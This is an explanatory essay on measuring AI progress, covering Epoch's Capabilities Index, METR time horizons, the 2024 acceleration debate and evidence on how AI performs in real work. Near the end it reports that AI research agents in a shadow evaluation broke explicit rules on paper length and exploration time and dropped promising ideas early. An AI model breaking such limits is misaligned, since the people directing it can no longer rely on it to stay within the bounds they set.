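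Epoch AI scales the published index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. One unit in the paper is about 24 points on the index. The choice of scale does not affect comparisons between models, just as choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit does not affect which of two days was warmer.

Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 142.5 in an early version of the index and 146.9 by September 2026. New benchmark results or a different choice of reasoning settings could explain the increase, which is about as large as four months of progress by the best models.

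The overall rate of progress depends less on particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the calculation 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, the median was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. In November 2026 Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian statistical model, which has better-justified uncertainty estimates, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Those estimates do not explain what a point on the index means.

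### What a number on the index predicts

One way to interpret the index is to convert it back into benchmark scores. The table shows results on three mathematics benchmarks from Epoch's early version of the index. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME imitates a difficult American competition for secondary-school students. FrontierMath here refers to its three original tiers. A dash means the data include no score.

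| Model | Index | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-70B | 117 | 70% | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | – | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini | 140 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | – | 87% | 25% |

The score on the competition problems rises by 70 percentage points as the index goes from 130 to 140, but by only 10 as it goes from 140 to 150. On FrontierMath, the same two steps add 10 and 14 percentage points. A ten-point step on the index can therefore correspond to a large gain on one test and a small one on another.

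The index also predicts time horizons fairly well. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between ability and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, meaning ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm. Only 18 individual benchmarks had enough data for the same comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath had an R² of 0.97, but this was based on only about ten models, too few to show that it predicts time horizons better than the index does.

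With time in minutes, the fitted relationship is:

time horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

It gives GPT-4 a time horizon of just under 4 minutes and GPT-5 one of about 3 hours, both close to METR's own figures. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index, compared with Epoch's rule of thumb of 5.

The index is calculated without METR's human times, so the close match is evidence that both measures reflect a broad improvement in models. But the R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because newer models do better on almost every test, and any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated.

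A single number also leaves out what particular models are good at. Claude models score higher than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, a test of working out where a picture was taken. Google's Gemini models score higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham, who found that two numbers account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. One is roughly the general ability that the index measures. Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong programming combined with weak vision and mathematics.

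Epoch now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. If a model scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the general index is still a better measure of overall ability than time horizons, because it draws on more data from more varied tasks. That is a good reason to prefer it for ranking models, but it does not show that a one-point gain represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

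### Are equal steps equal gains in ability?

A running race illustrates three types of scale. Finishing places form an ordinal scale, which shows who beat whom but not by how much. The clock times at which runners finish form an interval scale. The gap from 10:02 to 10:04 is as long as the gap from 10:04 to 10:06, but it makes no sense to call 10:04 a multiple of 10:02. Elapsed times form a ratio scale because they have a true zero, so a runner who finishes in 40 minutes takes twice as long as one who finishes in 20.

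An ordinal scale is enough to say that one model is better than another. Saying that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, and saying that one model is twice as capable as another requires a ratio scale. The index is clearly not a ratio scale, since Epoch could have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 any two numbers. The dispute is over whether it is an interval scale.

Epoch AI says that, in theory, going from 100 to 110 on the index should be as "impressive" as going from 140 to 150, and a steeper trend should mean faster progress. Epoch adds that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index.

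In 2026, critics of AI progress charts argued that the benchmark scores cannot support this claim, because the equal steps come from the curve that Epoch assumes. Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted their data just as well (R² of 0.868 against 0.864). But the choice of curve can change which of two gains is larger. If one model improves from 27% to 50% on a benchmark and another from 88% to 98%, the second gain is nearly twice as large as the first on the logistic curve but less than half as large on the straight line.

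Overlapping benchmarks make the choice of curve matter less, because a model near the top of one benchmark is usually in the middle of a harder one, where the two curves are similar. The choice therefore mostly affects small differences between neighbouring models, and the broad rise since 2023 looks much the same with either curve.

Any scale that preserves the order of the models can fit the same scores if the curve changes to match. For example, if we replaced every ability C with e^C, transformed every difficulty the same way, and redrew the curve to match, the predicted scores would be identical, but a steady rise in ability would become an exponential one. Epoch rules this out by assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. That assumption is a convention that makes the calculation possible, and benchmark scores can't prove it.

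Intelligence tests have the same problem. Traditional IQ tests rank people and then fit the ranks to a bell curve with an average of 100. The step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 because the designers defined it that way.

People's impressions of new models do not always match the size of the improvement on the index. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, yet many people found the later jump less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the estimates for the older models. Both explanations are plausible, and either would make people's impressions a poor check on the scale.

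### Why the same history can look straight or exponential

The best models' scores on the index have risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, while their time horizons have grown exponentially. Charts of the two measures largely show the same history on different scales, though people may expect steady improvement after looking at the first and explosive growth after looking at the second.

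METR's formula from the previous section, σ(α × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), has the same form as Epoch's, except that METR fits a slope for each model and Epoch fits one for each benchmark. The logarithm of the model's time horizon, log₂ h, takes the place of ability, and the logarithm of the human time, log₂ t, takes the place of difficulty. If ability rises steadily, the time horizon therefore doubles at a steady rate. According to Epoch AI, the best reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year. At 5 points per doubling, that is 2.8 doublings, or a sevenfold increase in time horizon, each year.

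One advantage of METR's scale over Epoch's is that it measures human times independently of the models' results. On most of METR's tasks, the models' failures were related to the logarithm of those times, though they could have been unrelated.

The exponential growth may still reflect how long people take on harder tasks more than how AI improves. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, a model that improves by one step a year will have an exponentially growing time horizon. For example, a teenager may need a minute for an easy equation, an hour for a hard competition problem and years of study for a research question. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in how long people take to answer test questions. To reach the research question, the teenager's ability would have to grow thousands of times over if measured by time, but only by a few steps if measured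 by difficulty, and the choice of scale is a matter of preference.

One critic used two versions of Claude Opus to test the idea that ability is proportional to the time horizon itself. METR puts the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719. If ability were proportional to the time horizon, this gain of 426 minutes would be a greater advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

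These figures are shaky. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, and at that value the gain over Opus 4.5 would be only 25 minutes. At the 80% success rate, the gain was only about 40% as large as all the earlier progress. But the argument doesn't depend on this pair of models, because in any exponential trend the latest doubling adds as much as all the previous ones together. Anyone who treats minutes as units of ability must therefore accept that, at every point in the trend, roughly the last four months brought more progress than all the time before them.

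The paradox disappears on a logarithmic scale, which METR often uses for its charts. Because the index has no true zero, it can measure progress since GPT-4 but not "all earlier progress". Epoch scores GPT-4 at 126.2, Opus 4.5 at 150.0 and Opus 4.6 at 155.0. The gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore about 21% of the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. The figure is also 21% when measured in doublings of the time horizon, starting from 4 minutes for GPT-4.

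This agreement makes the logarithmic scale look sensible, but it isn't independent proof because both measures rely on the same kind of curve. The critic's argument also depends on an assumption about intervals, since people find it persuasive only because they already feel sure that one update was smaller than decades of earlier progress. If that judgement is sound, people know a little about the size of advances as well as their order.

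### Did progress speed up in 2024, or did the tests change?

The question of scale matters most for the claim that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' rate of improvement nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports an increase from roughly 8 points a year to 15. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* adds that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, and treats the two findings as consistent.

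Epoch connects the acceleration with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. The dates fit only loosely, however. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dates the faster trend in time horizons to February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release o1-preview, the first reasoning model, until that September, and several models on the faster trend are not reasoning models. But there are too few record-setting models to date the change to within a few months.

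The method also produces false alarms. When Ho and colleagues applied it to simulated data in which progress never sped up, it found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on how noisy the data were and how long a period they covered. They therefore recommend the method for spotting possible accelerations that need further evidence.

Critics also raise the possibility that the tests changed at about the same time as the models. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. Many benchmarks from 2024 onwards test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models were trained to improve. As these tests were added to the index, "general ability" came closer to meaning what the new models did best.

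The formula cannot easily correct for this. Suppose the best score on a new benchmark rises from 20% to 80% in a year. That is a gain of 2.8 units if the benchmark's slope is 1, but only 1.4 if the slope is 2. To estimate the slope, Epoch needs scores from models tested on both this benchmark and others, and it must assume that every benchmark follows the same type of curve. Older models help little because they score close to zero on new benchmarks.

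One critic found that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones. We would expect this if the new tests were especially good at separating reasoning models. But it proves little, because the slopes may really be steeper and the index may have correctly accounted for that. Many older benchmarks also have mostly scores near 0% or 100%, which makes their slopes hard to estimate.

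METR's task suite may have a similar break, because it combines very short software actions with longer tasks that require many steps. A model has to get every step right to finish a long task, so a small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly raise its chance of success. If a task has 20 steps and the model's success rate per step rises from 95% to 98%, its chance of completing the task rises from 36% to 67%. The best models started to move from the short tasks to the long ones around the time of the apparent acceleration. If the suite does have this break, the index and the time horizon do not confirm each other, because both may have switched to more reasoning-heavy tests just as reasoning models appeared.

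Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence against this explanation. Epoch compared eight possible trends, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity by a fixed date, on four measures. It fitted each trend to earlier data and checked how well the trend predicted later models' results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a new mathematics index. The trend that predicted best had separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast.

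The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models taking it must write machine-learning programs for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such restricted conditions. It also notes that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so the test could have missed a real change.

These results fit a real acceleration in the skills developers were training, though Epoch warns that the acceleration may not extend beyond programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The results also fit the critics' explanation better than the three-to-one count suggests. The mathematics index, like the general index, combines easier, older tests with harder, newer ones. WeirdML V2, the only one of the four measures that comes from a single benchmark, shows no break.

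But the critics cannot dismiss the acceleration just because the scale is uncertain. Smoothly stretching a scale can turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line, but it cannot remove a sudden one. The stretch multiplies the rates just before and just after the break by the same factor, so if progress doubled in speed on one scale, it doubled on the other too. Only a scale with a kink at exactly that level of ability could create or hide a sudden break. The change of tests is the critics' most important argument because it gives a specific reason why both scales might have a kink there.

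It is not yet clear from the data whether the change was sudden, because several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the two straight lines. Epoch says it most needs benchmarks that cover a wider range of models. A set of tasks on which both GPT-4 and the models of 2026 got middling scores would help more than another index built from old and new tests.

### Using hours or dollars instead

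Units that have meaning outside the test, such as hours or dollars, would avoid part of the problem. An hour of work is twice as long as half an hour regardless of which models exist, and the value of a dollar does not depend on a benchmark's slope. One of the critics is therefore more comfortable with measures such as time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, or how much faster people work with AI.

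But a ratio scale for hours or dollars is not automatically a ratio scale for ability. Running faster helps a footballer, but running 10% faster doesn't make a footballer 10% better. Similarly, time horizons measure task length in minutes, but not how much a longer task is worth. Wins in games come closest to a natural unit of ability, because being good at chess largely means beating other players, but most work has no opponent and no agreed result that counts as winning.

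Another critic considers economic measures the least bad option. They directly measure something people care about, and policymakers do not need a theory of intelligence to see that it would matter if unemployment doubled. But economic measures are slow, and they also reflect factors other than ability. A company's revenue can grow because its model improved, because it cut its prices, or because customers learned to use last year's model.

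Revenue and task length can give a practical sense of what a gain on the index means. The AI Futures Project found that a 15-point rise in the index accompanied a tenfold rise in the leading company's revenue, so a 5-point rise corresponds to slightly more than a doubling. A 5-point rise also corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon, meaning tasks about twice as long. Neither relationship has to continue, and both come from a few years in which nearly everything about AI was growing.

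### What survives if only the order counts

Even a sceptic who trusts only the index's ranking of models can learn a good deal from it. Epoch's 90% intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 (148.0 to 152.7) and Opus 4.6 (153.3 to 156.6) do not overlap, so Opus 4.6 is very probably better on this mix of benchmarks. The ranking depends on the mix, however, and including more programming tests would favour Claude models.

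The order of models does not show how fast AI is progressing. A critic calculated that replacing each model's index value with its rank would leave the chart almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97. But how fast ranks rise depends on how often companies release models. If a company released 100 slightly improved versions instead of one large upgrade, the top rank would climb by 100 places instead of one, even though the company's best model would be no better.

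Delays between models are more useful because they are measured in calendar time, so stretching the index's scale doesn't change them. In Epoch's September 2026 data, ten models set records between September 2024 and February 2026, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its GPT-5.3 Codex. A Chinese model matched each of them four to nine months later, with no clear trend in the delay. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, matched GPT-5 after exactly eight months.

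Uncertainty in the index can shift any one of these delays by months, since the best models are often only a point or two apart. The true delays may also be longer, because many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and Epoch reports some evidence that developers train such models more aggressively towards benchmarks. Even so, someone who rejects every claim about the size of a point can use these delays to argue about whether Chinese developers are catching up.

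## Test scores compared with results in real work

Time horizons and capability indices both come from test tasks, so neither can show how much of a model's ability carries over to paid work. Researchers have tried to measure this by asking programmers to review AI-written code, timing people with and without AI, and counting how much code they produce. OpenAI and Google have also published records of what AI agents complete inside their own companies. Most of this evidence shows AI doing worse at real work than on tests, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what counts as success.

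### What a test task leaves out

METR has listed several ways its tasks differ from real ones, and Transformer quotes part of the list. A program scores every task, so the answer needs a fixed format and the model seldom has to decide what a good result would look like. No task involves working with or competing against other agents. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes.

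Suppose a company wants a faster website. In a test, the model would get the name of the slow page, a target such as loading in under a second, and a copy of the site that it could safely break. An employee given the same job might have to find out which pages customers complain about, ask a colleague why the slow code exists, and keep the site running during the change. Lee points out that at work it is sometimes unclear which task needs doing.

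The employee also knows things that a test leaves out, such as how the company's code fits together and what colleagues have already tried. METR's human testers lack this knowledge too, which lengthens the completion times METR records for humans.

Some differences between benchmarks and real work make the benchmarks harder. At work, a person can answer an agent's questions, point out a mistake and ask for another version, while most benchmarks allow none of this. So a list of differences can't show whether a score overstates a model's usefulness, or by how much.

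### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench Verified counts a programming problem as solved when the model's code passes the hidden tests. In a real open-source project, one of the programmers who maintain it also has to accept the change.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects to review 296 code changes by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers worked on GitHub, where they normally review code, and did not know whether a person or a model had written a given change. They could accept each change or ask for revisions.

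Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divides each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores. METR's counts imply that about 56% of the models' attempts passed the tests and about 32% would have satisfied the maintainers. METR concludes that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code that passed.

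Some of the rejected changes were just verbose or ignored the project's style. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. A newer model could also improve by one standard and hardly at all by the other. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of changes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers accepted barely moved because so much of the newly passing code was poor. From Claude 4 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, only three more changes passed, but the quality of the code improved.

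The average gap is strong evidence that a SWE-bench score does not measure the share of real problems a model can fix acceptably in one attempt. It is weaker evidence about what the models could do with help, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally read the reviewer's comments and revise. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the style faults.

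METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. In a check of 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, the tests had rejected good code on one task. OpenAI's audit found this fault much more often among the tasks its o3 model struggled with. If the maintainers had seen more of the failed changes, the gap might have been a little smaller.

METR reports that acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this only weak evidence. When it included only models that led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

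METR's time-horizon curve gives a rough estimate of how much a stricter standard shortens a horizon. A fall in success from 56% to 32% lowers the log-odds of success by about one. With the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example, that equals 1.7 doublings of task length, so a four-hour horizon would shrink to about 75 minutes, assuming the log-odds fall by the same amount at every task length. If maintainers instead rejected the same share of passing code at every length, a model would have to pass the tests 88% of the time for maintainers to accept half its work, and the horizon would shrink to about 23 minutes.

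If the doubling time is four months, the two calculations give delays of about 7 and 13 months. Such a delay hardly affects a forecast for the 2030s, but it matters a lot to someone who expects AI to replace programmers next year. The delay would stay constant only if code quality improved as fast as test scores.

### Timing people with and without AI

AI can write acceptable code without saving anyone time, because people have to write the instructions, wait, and check the result. A randomised trial can measure the net effect on how long work takes. METR (2026) describes two trials in which experienced open-source developers listed the tasks they planned to do on their own projects. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI, and the developer recorded how long the task took.

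The first trial used data from February to June 2025 and found that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The result showed that AI could slow people down even when models had respectable benchmark scores. It applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on code they already knew well.

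METR began a second trial in August 2025, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

Taken literally, these results mean that developers worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI. The AI Futures Project used this range as one possible starting point for its uplift forecast. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considers even the central estimates unreliable, mainly because the developers who expected the most from AI stayed out of the trial or withheld the tasks where they thought AI would help most.

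Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts seven of them to nine hours and the other three to two hours. AI would then save 31% of the total time, but if the developer holds back those three tasks, the measured saving is only 10%.

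METR had cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made this worse. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. The quality of some developers' work differed with and without AI, so time alone doesn't capture the whole difference.

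*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis, looked for signs of the missing speedup in the tasks that METR did record. It estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. The developers could therefore partly predict where AI would help, which supports METR's explanation. But the submitted tasks cannot be used to estimate how much time AI would have saved on the ones that developers withheld.

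METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless says the new data suggest that newer models speed developers up materially. The developers' own accounts support a speedup, but the trial provides very little evidence about its size. METR also found in its first trial that people's estimates of their own speedup could be quite unreliable.

Each of the new designs METR is considering has a drawback. If METR assigns the tasks, developers cannot hold any back, but the trial may be less realistic because it may no longer draw on their knowledge of their own projects. If METR has each developer use AI for everything or for nothing, developers have less reason to choose tasks strategically, but even more of them may refuse to take part. Shorter trials with better pay could persuade more people to work without AI for a while.

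### More code and more research

Another approach is to count what people produce, which doesn't require anyone to work without AI. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026) found that the company's researchers were contributing code faster. Those who ran experiments also ran more of them in August 2026 than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so AI may not explain the whole increase.

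OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as counts like these. As agents take over some steps of research, the steps that are hardest to automate take up more of people's time and slow down the rest.

Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from this that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and noted that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

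A simple economic formula shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that research output grows with the amount of code raised to a power s, where s reflects how important coding is to the research:

increase in research = (increase in code)^s

Eight times the code yields 2 times the research if s is one third, and 2.8 times if s is one half. But if each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, the code has effectively increased only fourfold, and with s at one third, research grows by a factor of 1.6.

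We can't infer s from a count of code. If s is one quarter, eight times the code yields only 1.7 times the research. Under this formula, Anthropic's eightfold increase is therefore compatible with researcher uplift either somewhat below 2 or above it.

### What agents complete inside OpenAI

Records of what agents complete can avoid some of these problems because they cover tasks that employees wanted done. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates how often AI agents completed research tasks on their own. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

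The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, also reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. In broader categories, agents did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

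The mix of tasks can change the average success rate even if the models stay the same. An agent would succeed about 30% of the time if a tenth of its tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing code for running models, but 52% of the time if the two were split evenly. OpenAI warns that part of its reported improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate.

OpenAI's September report found that monitoring and technical help had become much more common uses of agents since January. These jobs are relatively easy, so more of them would raise the average, but researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level work, which would probably lower it. The published figures don't show which effect was larger among tasks of two to four hours. Running a fixed set of old requests on each new model would separate the effect of better models from the effect of different requests.

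For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether an agent had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed for each task. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Those probably included many open-ended tasks, so the published success rates may be too high for research as a whole. According to Naam, OpenAI updated the method in November, so the two reports' figures may not be directly comparable.

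In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That seems hard to reconcile with a success rate of 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Human help may explain the difference, because OpenAI's intern works under human direction. In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

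Agents can be very useful even if they often fail. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its people, to keep the best coding agents for three months, though the question was hypothetical. An agent that succeeds at 46% of four-hour tasks could save a lot of time if a researcher needs only a few minutes to describe each task and check the result, but it would save none if checking takes three hours.

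### Naam's 33-fold gap

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses company records to estimate time horizons and compares them with horizons projected from benchmarks. Naam estimates that agents inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. Inside Google, the figure is about nine minutes. The Google figure comes from a chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. The chart covers only one period, so it cannot show a trend.

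Naam projects the benchmark side of the comparison by converting capability-index scores into 80% time horizons, at about five points per doubling. He compares the company records with projected horizons of roughly nine hours, which is 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, and six hours, which is 41 times as long as Google's. Both projections are longer than the 80% horizon of three to four hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview in May. An error of five points on the index would double or halve the gap.

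A gap almost certainly exists. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America, which adds that people disagree about how to interpret this. It is harder to tell how much of the 33-fold difference reflects weaker performance by AI and how much comes from measuring tasks differently.

Employees sometimes make vague requests, or ask for things that nobody could do with the information and tools available, whereas METR does not. Counting these requests as failures lowers the agents' success rate even on very short tasks. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous and unsolvable requests and for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty does not change the overall conclusions much.

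OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. For each month, METR's curve is drawn through the two success rates, with the two groups of tasks assumed to last 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The table shows the resulting 80% horizons if some share of requests was impossible at every task length. The last column is the projected horizon of 528 minutes (33 × 16) divided by October's figure.

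| Impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Gap in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 33-fold |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 20-fold |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 12-fold |

Each curve has only two points and extends far below two hours, so the individual figures are very uncertain. The match between the first row and Naam's 16 minutes, which already includes an adjustment, may be a coincidence. But the table shows that a modest share of impossible requests could make the gap look nearly three times as large as it is.

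The share of requests assumed to be impossible also affects how fast the agents seem to be improving. Naam argues that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap is widening. The rough curves are consistent with his argument if no requests were impossible, because the horizon would then take about 19 months to double. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have doubled about every six months.

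At 50% success, growth looks even faster. Without adjustment, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months, which is a little slower than the four months Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart. The 80% horizon probably grew more slowly because some failures at work have little to do with a task's length. An agent without permission to open a file will fail at a two-minute task as surely as at a two-hour one, and such failures hold down the 80% horizon even as the model gets better at long tasks.

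Which success rate matters depends on how people use the agent. Someone who wants to leave it unsupervised needs a success rate of at least 80%, and Naam's figures suggest that agents may not yet achieve this even on short jobs. The 50% horizon is more useful to a researcher who runs several agents at once and discards the failed attempts.

The human times may also differ. METR's times describe newcomers, while an OpenAI researcher usually knows the company's code. Naam acknowledges that an expert may be up to ten times as fast and points out that the gap is larger than that, but the difference in speed still accounts for part of it. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who work three times as fast as METR's testers, the 33-fold gap shrinks to 11-fold, and if they work ten times as fast, it shrinks to about threefold. Nobody has had METR's testers and OpenAI's researchers attempt the same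 tasks, which would be the most direct way to find out.

The two sides also choose tasks differently. METR picks tasks in advance and gives all of them to every model. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate after months of experience with the agents, and they may avoid jobs they expect the agents to fail or keep trying harder ones. They can also start with a short request and clarify it later, so the same agent would be rated as more autonomous on a benchmark with complete instructions.

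Naam's numbers are therefore good evidence that a nine-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI "can do a day's work at OpenAI". They are a much less reliable measure of how far AI's performance in real work lags behind its benchmark results. Correcting for the impossible requests and the different human times could shrink the gap, and the two effects multiply. Including the omitted tasks with uncertain outcomes would probably widen it, since agents probably do worse on those.

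For forecasters, the growth rate matters more than the exact size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons double every 3.6 months, agents at work will reach today's projected benchmark level in 18 months. If the horizon at work doubles every six months, they will take about two and a half years, and if it doubles every 19 months, about eight years. Several more rounds of company data, collected the same way, would narrow this range considerably.

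### Tasks that call for judgement

Much of the work OpenAI records has an outcome that someone can check, such as whether a training run started. METR has begun testing skills that matter for AI research but are harder to check. Kinniment and colleagues included two such tests in METR's November update. Newsroom America summarises the update, drawing on MIT Technology Review.

In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the proposals. The task requires a model to think of something worth measuring and to foresee how a test might go wrong. METR's staff considered none of the proposals useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas they rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar".

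The other test asked models to score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used a set of rated conceptual arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, in testing Opus 5.5 before its September release. Such tests need human ratings instead of an answer key. If the raters disagree or share a bias, a model can lose points for a judgement just as reasonable as theirs.

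Both results support the view that AI is better at work a computer can check. They don't yet provide a growth rate, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" are grades, and nobody knows how far apart they are. The evaluation designs are also expensive to score because experts have to read each one. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

The rejected AI-written papers that Kapoor and colleagues cite came from a test closer to a complete research project, which they call a "shadow evaluation". AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes the method. The researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers wrote down their main research questions, and AI agents tried to answer them independently. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. Because the papers were unpublished,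 the agents could not have learned the results in training or found them online.

The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had soon abandoned these after trying them on poor or artificial data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents mostly added caveats to their existing findings instead of changing their approach.

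The agents also spent less than half of their budget for model use and broke explicit rules on paper length and exploration time. Better scaffolds could fix some of this, since software can easily remind an agent of a limit or stop it from finishing early. Giving up promising ideas on weak evidence looks more like poor judgement, though more practice or better instructions might help with that too.

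Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents would succeed. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Hiding the authorship and adding reviewers who had not worked on the original papers would reduce the risk of bias. But the new reviewers would lack the months of experience that helped the original authors recognise a poor answer.

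OpenAI's staff gave a similar account of where people still have the advantage. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, they said most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people. Some who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with important insights. Another believed people were still better at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

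## The 2026 dispute over whether AI progress has sped up

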